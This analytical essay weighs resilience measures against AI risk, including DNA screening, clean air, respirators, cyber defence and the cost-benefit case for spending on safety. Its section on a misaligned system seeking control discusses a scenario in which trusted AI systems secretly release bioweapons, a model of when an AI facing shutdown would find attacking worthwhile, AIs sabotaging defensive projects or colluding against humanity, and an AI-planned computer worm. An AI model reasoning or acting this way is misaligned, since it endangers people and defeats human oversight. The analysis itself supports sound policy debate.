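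AI seems to help more with work on a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on biology tasks relevant to security. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Earlier trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mostly found no significant improvement with AI, but they were small and used older models.

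A more recent trial compared a new model, Beam, with the open-weight Kimi K3 as helpers for novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and had a significant outlier. Novices with a written plan would also still be far from producing a working virus.

AI companies have become less reassuring about their own models. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for new ones. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, explaining that a model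 crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace rare expert talent. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* objects that the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 may rest on tests with fewer than ten experts.

Most of the specialists interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about trained people than about novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London likewise says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI can amplify existing expertise. The same article reports that Anthropic found five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar work, so it is hard to tell which users are dangerous.

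Skill may not be the main thing that prevents attacks, though. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are still extremely rare. If few capable people want to carry one out, giving many more people the skills may add fewer attacks than you would expect from the increase in numbers.

### Defences against an engineered pathogen

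DNA screening can make an attack less likely, but AI can redesign sequences to get past it. Company safeguards alone can't make up for this weakness, because anyone can download and modify an open model, as *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) points out. Lack of laboratory experience is also a barrier, but *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on it, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills.

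A deliberate release would leave less time to respond than a natural outbreak. If infections double every week, a natural outbreak takes about ten weeks to grow from one case to 1,000. An attacker who infects 1,000 people at the start removes those ten weeks. Early detection, and any vaccine that depends on it, may therefore prevent a smaller share of the loss. An attacker could also choose a virus that existing types of vaccine handle badly, or release several at once and overwhelm vaccine factories. Masks and clean air keep more of their value because their effect doesn't depend on which virus is released.

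Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives an optimistic estimate of the combined effect of such measures in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold, which should be enough to stop even measles, in which each case infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

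The care home trials of air cleaning suggest a smaller effect, because people catch infections in many places. If half of all transmission happens in rooms with cleaner air, and the equipment cuts it fourfold there, overall transmission falls only by a factor of 1.6, and the three measures together reduce it about sevenfold. That would still stop a virus like the original strain of COVID-19, with which each case infected about three others, but not measles. The sevenfold reduction also depends on nearly everyone who tests positive staying at home.

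### Attackers look for the weakest point

An attacker searches for gaps in a country's defences. Suppose an attacker can choose among three routes to a weapon, with a 50%, 45% and 40% chance of success. If a government closes the best route, the attacker switches to the next one and still has a 45% chance, so the measure removes only a tenth of the risk. If a natural pandemic could arrive by three equally likely routes, closing one would remove a third of the risk, because the other two would not become more likely.

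Judging measures one at a time can therefore be misleading. Closing the 40% route alone achieves nothing, because the attacker would have used another route anyway, but closing it after the other two lowers the attacker's chance of success from 40% to zero. Screening DNA orders and guarding laboratory collections of viruses may be worth their cost together even if neither would be worth it alone.

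The example assumes that the attacker knows the odds and can use any route. An attacker who chose a route blindly would start with an average chance of 45%, which would fall to 28% if the government secretly closed the best one. Attackers also differ in what they can do, and a RAND report from August 2026 sorts them into six profiles, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report concludes that a lack of information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training. A state has its own laboratories, so other countries mostly have to deter it.

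Closing the best route also helps somewhat when the attacker can switch to another, because the alternative may be slower, more expensive or easier to notice. If the alternative takes an extra year, and the police have a 3% chance each month of discovering the plot, the attacker's chance of success falls from 45% to 31%. An attacker with little money may not be able to switch at all.

Preparation may also deter attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, and a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) has the same idea in its title, *Deterrence by Resilience*. A government considering an attack has less reason to risk retaliation if it expects masks and vaccines to limit the harm. Deterrence is less likely to work on a group that wants to kill as many people as it can, since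 even a partial success would serve its purpose.

Measures that limit the loss are harder to get around because they work no matter how the attacker obtained the weapon. Masks and vaccines are useful against a virus whether it came from a stolen sample or was made from ordered DNA, but neither would help if the attacker released a crop disease instead.

### Cyberattacks that AI runs by itself

An offline backup protects a hospital in the same way whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. This makes r easier to estimate for cyberattacks than for most AI dangers, since ordinary break-ins already show how well the defences work. But AI may increase the scale of attacks. A criminal group can handle only so many victims at a time, while copies of an AI model could attack a thousand utilities at once. That would quickly overwhelm outside technicians, so a utility would benefit more from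 being able to run by hand without help.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, AI models have taken over simulated company networks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI* that researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype virus that uses an AI model to plan its next move. It runs the model on the computers it breaks into. The virus uses open-weight models, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account. Barriers between networks could confine it, and installing security fixes would leave it fewer ways in.

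Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are fairly optimistic. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that software makers have faced something similar before. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found certain flaws faster than any person could. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because developers had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rougher transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want governments to pay for help.

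The comparison is convincing for a company that can fix its own products quickly, but less convincing for a waterworks, because finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Open-source maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with. With the older tools, people also still had to turn a flaw into an attack, which AI models can increasingly do themselves.

### How much time defenders would have

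Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience partly because they doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI from spreading. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, because any given capability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. She calls the time between when a dangerous capability is first developed and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to train utility staff, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She also supports modest delays in releasing new capabilities, because they lengthen the buffer.

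Estimates of the buffer's length differ. Toner writes that it often takes a couple of years before a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a powerful laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months. Even two years is less time than some defences require. A government could probably buy masks within a year, but ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine proposed defences would take more than four years to build.

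If building takes longer than the buffer lasts, governments have to start before the dangerous capability exists, when they can't be sure it will ever arrive. Large co-benefits make that decision easier, because the money isn't wasted if the capability never arrives. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that people can't control.

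### A misaligned system that seeks control

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its pessimistic ending, AI systems trusted by companies and governments secretly spread a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kill almost everyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

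Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He claims that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he doesn't expect people to win such a conflict easily.

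Whether he is right depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose it values full control at 100, its present position at 70 and a failed attack at zero. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 70%, so defences that lowered the chance from 90% to 60% would deter it. If it expected people to shut it down soon, it might value its present position at only 20, and a 60% chance would still make attacking worthwhile. An AI could also wait for its chances to improve.

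*Building global resilience to AI risks*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, suggests making peaceful behaviour more attractive to AI systems, perhaps by guaranteeing even misaligned ones some resources. It also suggests raising the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity. Its proposals include ways to shut down dangerous systems, training to help officials resist bribery and blackmail, keeping AI out of nuclear command, and closing weaknesses in pandemic defence that a hostile AI might exploit.

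A higher threshold mostly delays the danger if AI keeps improving. If the relevant capability doubled every six months, defences that doubled the threshold would provide six more months. That delay could be extremely valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control the AI, and worth little otherwise. The proposals also vary in how much they help with other problems. Pandemic defences help in any pandemic, and officials who can recognise manipulation may avoid ordinary fraud, but a plan for disconnecting a rogue AI has few other uses.

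Buterin states three preconditions for his argument:

- Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security.
- The AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- The AI can't persuade people that there is no need to defend themselves.

If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold about a third of the time. Secure software makes hacking less likely to succeed, but air filters and stockpiles do nothing about persuasion. Buterin proposes countering persuasion with AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their users' interests.

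Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario's pessimistic ending nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. The best AI systems are all misaligned, and people depend on them to develop new defences. The systems could publicly work on many useful projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects. A great idea that the experts listed and the AI left out would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's employees would agree on what such an omission meant.

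Masks and filters that people install before such systems exist partly avoid this problem, since no misaligned AI could have sabotaged their design. A misaligned AI could still choose an attack that they don't protect against.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and that it might win by methods nobody had imagined. In the same way, a beginner at chess can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski argued similarly that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can think of, so finding the flaws in one plan proves little.

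The chess comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A champion with only a king and two pawns would lose to many amateurs. An AI with no money, robots or secure computers might be similarly weak, and defences could then matter a great deal. In "AI 2027", though, people give the AI systems factories and political influence long before the attack. The argument that hardening is hopeless is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence that people already trust than for systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which better security could plausibly have stopped.

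Yudkowsky also doubts that people would build defences in time. In a comment on the discussion, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research. The United States has since barred federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, more than six years after the pandemic began.

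### Taking power without an attack

A small group could use AI to seize power without releasing a virus or breaking into a power plant. Rulers normally need soldiers, police and civil servants to obey them, and AI systems could replace many of these people. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that the heads of one or two AI companies, together with an American president, could align the AI to themselves and gain unaccountable power.

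Clean air and DNA screening have no bearing on this danger. Secure software can stop outsiders from taking over military systems, but not the people who already command them. It might even help those people by making the systems harder for their opponents to interrupt. Courts, legislatures and limits on what a government may automate are much more relevant.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. This involves no attack either, so there may be no single moment to raise an alarm and no sudden loss for a stockpile to reduce. Manual operation helps somewhat, because a utility that can run without AI can still switch it off. Being able to switch AI off is less useful to a government that has let it write budgets for ten years and has no staff left who could do the work.

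Resilience could help here indirectly by making widely available AI less dangerous, which would give governments less reason to acquire powers over it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that stopping the spread of dangerous AI would require governments to control which models companies may release and perhaps which research they may publish. Buterin similarly prefers measures that make everyone harder to harm over a single authority that watches everyone. But some resilience measures involve surveillance, and a government that wanted to hold on to power could misuse them.

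### Where the positions part

The disagreements depend largely on how fast AI improves, how many competing systems there are, and whether defenders have AI as good as their attackers'.

| Position | Main danger considered | Speed of progress | Competing systems | Defenders' AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misuse | Slow enough for ordinary policy | Many, with open models close behind | The same tools as attackers |
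| Toner | Misuse | Slow enough to leave a buffer | Few at first, many later | Better than most attackers' for a time |
| Buterin | Misaligned AI | Safer if slower | Several, none dominant | Slightly weaker may be enough |
| Kokotajlo | Misaligned AI | Fast | Few, possibly merged | Too weak, or misaligned |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | Makes little difference | All probably misaligned | Untrustworthy |

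Founders Pledge is harder to place, since it recommends preparing for several of these possibilities at once.

The speed of AI progress determines how much a short lead matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader's capability and its rivals' stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every year, a developer who is six months ahead always has an AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the growth rate itself rises, that ratio increases. If capability rose in inverse proportion to the time left before some date, the same six-month lead would make the leader's AI 1.1 times as capable as its rival's five years before that date, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before. No real technology could follow that curve all the way, but even part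 of it would make a defender that is slightly behind much less useful.

Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI and at least one of them had an aligned system. However, he expects the extra work of building an aligned system to put a company more than three months behind. Davidson thought a defender could safely be six months behind, because spreading machinery across the world and preparing a takeover would take years. Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide what they gained. More competitors therefore improve the odds mainly if at least one of them has an aligned system.

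Getting good enough AI is less of a problem for defenders when the danger is misuse, because AI companies can give them a new model before attackers can get it. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab partly for this kind of work, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But if the danger comes from the newest model itself, giving defenders early access to it could make matters worse. They would have to use older, weaker models that they had more reason to trust, or equipment that doesn't need AI.

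## Is an investment that is good in every scenario also the best response to AI risk?

Air cleaners and masks may be worth buying even if AI turns out to be safe, but the same money might reduce AI risk more if it were spent on something else. Large co-benefits don't make a measure more effective against AI risk, and they may mean that somebody else would have paid for it.

### Why one measure is rarely best for two aims

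In a 2016 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor, called this problem "suspicious convergence". He imagined an opera enthusiast who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his listener says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. The enthusiast could be right, but more likely he started with the opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

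Two aims can be closely related without having the same best option. Suppose planners rate ten measures on how well they prevent ordinary illness and how well they reduce AI risk. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.5, the best measure against illness is also the best against AI risk only about 30% of the time. On average, its advantage over a typical measure in reducing AI risk is half that of the best measure against AI risk. That makes it a decent choice, but probably not the best one for somebody who cares only about AI. The same measure is more likely to be best for both aims if there are fewer options, the correlation is stronger, or a few options are far better than the rest.

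### What would change if only AI mattered

Cleaner air in schools is one of the better everyday investments. The United States has roughly 50 million pupils, who would fill 2.6 million classrooms of 19. Cleaning the air would cost about $4.5 billion a year, at $1,700 per classroom. If it prevented 15% of the children's infections, and each prevented infection was worth $150, the net gain would be about $2.3 billion a year.

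In a lethal pandemic, though, schools would probably close, leaving the equipment to clean the air in empty rooms. Portable filters could be moved to power stations, but ceiling lamps would be harder to move. A planner who cared only about AI-made pathogens would first protect the workers whose absence could make society collapse. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that labour shortages could spread from one vital sector to another, and recommends better workplace air, changes to shifts and safe on-site housing for workers. Reusable masks for 40 million workers in these sectors would cost about $200 million a year, less than a twentieth of the cost of the school programme.

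The masks might also differ. Founders Pledge doubts that ordinary N95s would protect vital workers well enough in a highly contagious pandemic, and favours elastomeric or powered respirators. *The four pillars*, the proposal that puts protective equipment first, aims for defences that would work against the most sophisticated engineered pathogens. It cites Soviet attempts to combine smallpox with Ebola and to make plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotics. The table shows how the two aims lead to different designs.

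| Decision | If only everyday benefits count | If only AI risk counts |
|---|---|---|
| People to protect first | Children in crowded classrooms | Workers who keep power, water and food available |
| Main equipment | Quiet air cleaners | Respirators that also filter exhaled air |
| Disease to plan for | Colds and influenza | A pathogen that drugs and vaccines may not stop |
| Continuing work | Replacing filters | Storage, fit tests and drills |
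| Evidence of success | Fewer sick days | Workers stay safe enough to keep working |

Respirators are useful even without AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* notes that in 2020 millions of workers lacked adequate masks and often had higher death rates than the general public. But the best respirator programme for another COVID-19 might spend less on exhaled-air filters and drills, and more on comfortable masks, than one designed for AI risk.

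### Would somebody else have paid?

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without a particular buyer's money. If there is a probability q that somebody else would have paid for the same thing, the buyer adds only:

**Added value = (1 − q) × value of the measure**

Suppose a donor can spend $10 million either on school air cleaners that avert $30 million in expected losses from AI or on respirators that avert $20 million. If there is a 70% chance that school districts would have bought the air cleaners anyway, but only a 10% chance that anyone else would have bought the respirators, the donor averts an additional $9 million in expected losses with the air cleaners and $18 million with the respirators. This slightly understates the value of the air cleaners, because the districts would have money left over for something else, though probably not for reducing AI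 risk.

Large co-benefits should raise q, since they give schools, hospitals and governments their own reasons to pay. A donor who cares about AI risk would then do better funding measures with few other supporters.

Many investments with very high estimated returns remain unfunded. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that their proposed vaccine factories would produce a net gain of about $500 billion, but no government has built anything close to them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest this is because, although a safer world benefits many people, the few who work for one give up far more than they personally gain, and politicians get little credit for it. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley found that COVID-19 had not led to much more funding for preventing future pandemics.

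Donors should therefore estimate q from what other buyers actually do. The managers of the American stockpile failed to do this when they relied on hospitals to stock masks. Philanthropy also pays for much of the work on extreme biological risks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given out hundreds of millions of dollars through its biosecurity programme, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with the programme's head.

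A donor's money may achieve little even where a problem has long been neglected, because the estimated returns may be too high or whatever stops the government from acting may also stop the donor. But co-benefits can make persuading a government to pay more worthwhile, even if they make it less worthwhile for a donor to pay directly. If a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a $2 billion government purchase by one percentage point, it produces $20 million of spending on average. Such a campaign is more likely to succeed if there is a good case for the purchase even without AI risk. Founders Pledge has taken this approach with two grants for policy advocacy on better respirators.

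### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes, even if future generations don't count at all. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a combined risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1%.

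They propose a set of measures that includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. At least five-ninths of people would die in a global catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
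2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. At that reduction, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

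Most of these inputs are conservative, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across many possible versions of the world, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The programme would break even if they did so in about one in 1,600. If AI posed no risk, Ord's other two estimates would imply a risk of about 0.8% per decade. The measures would then have to remove an eighth of the risk to achieve the same reduction, compared with about a twentieth if AI is included. That is more demanding but still plausible. The calculation also covers the whole set of measures, so it can't show that any particular one is worth buying.

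A footnote gives a separate case for the pandemic measures that leaves out AI. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, including the value of lives and health. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. To achieve that reduction, the measures would have to prevent a fifth of such pandemics if the yearly chance is 1%, or 7–10% of them if it is 2–3%, as Madhav and colleagues estimate.

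Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. This is weaker than the opera enthusiast's claim. They say only that most of the best measures for the long-term future would also save enough present lives to justify their cost, not that one measure is best for both aims. A donor with $10 million has to rank these measures, unlike a government that can afford them all.

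They also expect extra spending to achieve less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer research that halved the first probability would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and early detection that halved the second would then cut it by only another 0.25 points.

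Shulman and Thornley admit some exceptions, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would hardly change the number of people who die, so saving present lives can't justify them on its own. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

### How much would it be worth spending on AI risk?

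In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks the same question about AI alone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year. Spending that amount over 20 years would take at least 5% of national output each year.

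This is the value of removing the entire 1% risk, so Jones also has to assume how well the spending works. His baseline is that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. After spending g years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is:

**Risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^g**

In the March 2025 working version of this model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In 33.1% of the simulations the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

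The baseline result seems far too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The model appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years of spending, and the simulations would have the same problem. The table instead compares total costs and benefits per American, valuing each life at $10 million and not discounting.

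| Assumption about effectiveness | Cost | Fall in risk of death | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, one year's GDP | $85,000 | 0.25 points | $25,000 |
| Jones's baseline, 1% of GDP for ten years | $8,500 | 0.033 points | $3,300 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $1,200 | 0.055 points | $5,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $1,200 | 0.28 points | $28,000 |

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending even 1% of GDP a year would cost more than it gained. That spending would break even if it reduced the risk about two and a half times as much as he assumes. Shulman and Thornley, whose measures also address nuclear war and pandemics, assume a much larger effect per dollar. Nobody has measured the effect in either case. The $100,000 figure shows that a lot of spending could be justified if it worked, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure works.

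Very large spending on AI safety could even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) points out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. The commenter worries about what spending $100 billion a year might do.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, objects to Jones's comparison of AI risk with everyday safety. Jones assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, but society may not value extinction that way. People who stayed home during COVID-19 protected themselves as well as others, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay.

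Chevalier uses spending on asteroid defence to test what governments will actually pay. She estimates that a generous $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance that an asteroid would kill the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Public opposition can't explain the low figure, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people have trouble judging very small probabilities, and expects the problem to be worse for AI because experts disagree about the risk.

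Her comparison doesn't show that $0.75 million is the right value, because governments may be spending too little. It does suggest that it will be hard to raise the money by citing AI risk alone. Co-benefits help because a country keeps many of them for itself. For example, masks protect its own workers in the next pandemic, whatever other countries do.

### When the co-benefit should decide

Co-benefits should count most when people who must approve a purchase together disagree about p, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Suppose two programmes each cost $1 billion. School air cleaning yields $1.3 billion in co-benefits and would avert $10 billion of losses in an AI catastrophe. A respirator programme yields $0.2 billion in co-benefits but would avert $50 billion of losses. By the net-value formula, the respirators are better if p is above 2.75%.

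A sceptic who puts p at 0.1% expects to gain $0.31 billion from air cleaning and lose $0.75 billion on respirators. Somebody who puts it at 10% expects to gain $1.3 billion from air cleaning and $4.2 billion from respirators. They can agree on air cleaning, though the second person gives up the much larger gain they expect from respirators. A single donor who considers both probabilities equally likely should use the average, about 5%, and buy the respirators, because that donor has nobody to compromise with.

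Weak evidence for the AI-specific measure is another reason to choose the one with co-benefits. If the respirator programme has only a one-in-four chance of working as planned, perhaps because workers may not wear the masks, it averts $12.5 billion on average instead of $50 billion. Air cleaning is then better unless p is above 44%. But the proven measure must also address the danger, and clean air does nothing about a seizure of power. Testing whether workers will wear respirators might also cost little compared with either programme.

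Co-benefits can help sustain spending that voters have to support for decades. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't maintain a policy that requires people to pay much more than they think it is worth to them. A programme that most voters value for ordinary reasons may therefore reduce AI risk more than a better-designed one that the next government cancels. Donors who worry about AI could pay for whatever the ordinary version leaves out, such as filters for exhaled air and drills for power station staff.

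## How have advocates used the co-benefit argument, and what did it gain or cost them?

Since 2023, people with different views of AI have recommended many of the same defences. Some expect superintelligence within a few years, while others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Cleaner air and DNA screening could be useful either way, so both groups can support them without settling that dispute. In June 2026 this argument helped unite the heads of the largest AI companies, some of their critics and several makers of synthetic DNA behind one demand. Turning the agreement into law has been harder, and the demand required nothing of AI companies.

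### From d/acc to the OpenAI Foundation

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin gave the argument a name, "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. He asked developers and funders to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, vaccines, secure software and tools for judging information. He spent much of the essay explaining why AI could be more dangerous than earlier inventions, but he also told several political and intellectual movements why d/acc suited what they already believed. He presented it to effective altruists as a new name for developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and to people who wanted faster technology in general as a more selective version of their own programme.

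By January 2025 Buterin was less sure that defences would be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* he added legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If liability proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Such a pause has few co-benefits, so he had to defend it on the danger of AI alone.

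In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan started from the opposite forecast. They expect AI to remain a tool that people control, and they asked governments to favour policies that work under several forecasts. Their list of measures that would help whatever AI becomes includes early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They put the open release of AI models in a separate group of measures that are important if AI is a normal technology. Somebody who fears superintelligence might well oppose open release, so the co-benefit argument covers only part of what Kapoor and Narayanan propose.

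The Institute for Progress turned the argument into a list of projects called the Launch Sequence, which it describes as ideas to prepare the world for advanced AI. One of them, the Great Refactor, asked for about $100 million to translate old software. In their essay on DNA screening, Sentinel Bio's staff asked governments to make screening mandatory and called for five times as many people to work on it. By their count, fewer than 50 people worldwide did so full-time. They had compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points where someone might stop an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

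In that essay, Sentinel's staff treat screening as urgent because they expect AI to enable many more people to carry out biological work before vaccines and protective equipment are ready. They want screening to allow more time to prepare those defenses. But much of their evidence doesn't involve AI. For example, they had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. They also consider getting more companies to screen more urgent than addressing AI-designed sequences that evade screening.

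The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money to spend. Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, now runs the Foundation's AI Resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe only after societies added hydrants, insulated wires, testing laboratories and building codes. When he announced the programme's plans in 2026, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

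Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with electricity but conclude that society will have decades to adjust, while Zaremba thinks resilience to AI has to develop within years. People can therefore use the same history to support incompatible forecasts, which may be why it is so useful for building coalitions.

### Who signed the June 2026 letter

The open letter for mandatory DNA screening appeared on 3 June 2026. According to GEN, its main organisers were IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists 68 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Meta's chief AI officer, and eight people from three companies that make synthetic DNA. Kapoor, the technology critic Tristan Harris, the economist Alex Tabarrok and several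 former national security officials also signed.

The signatories call themselves "experts with a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy". They write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments have recognised the danger for decades. But AI is also why they asked Congress to act in its current session. Although they concede that the evidence about present threats is "genuinely mixed", they expect AI to keep improving and see a real possibility that it will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons.

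These claims are compatible, but the first is easy to overstate. Someone who dismisses AI risk could support screening, but its value without AI is so uncertain that a person's view of AI can still determine how much they should be willing to pay for it.

The letter's main achievement was the range of its signatories. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes Ben Brooks, a signatory affiliated with the Harvard center, who wrote that the letter brought together "some unusual bedfellows". GEN's introduction calls screening "both pro-AI and pro-safety". Industry support was less surprising. Quartz (2026) points out that Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two of the DNA companies that signed, already belonged to the consortium whose members screen voluntarily, so a law would mainly burden their competitors.

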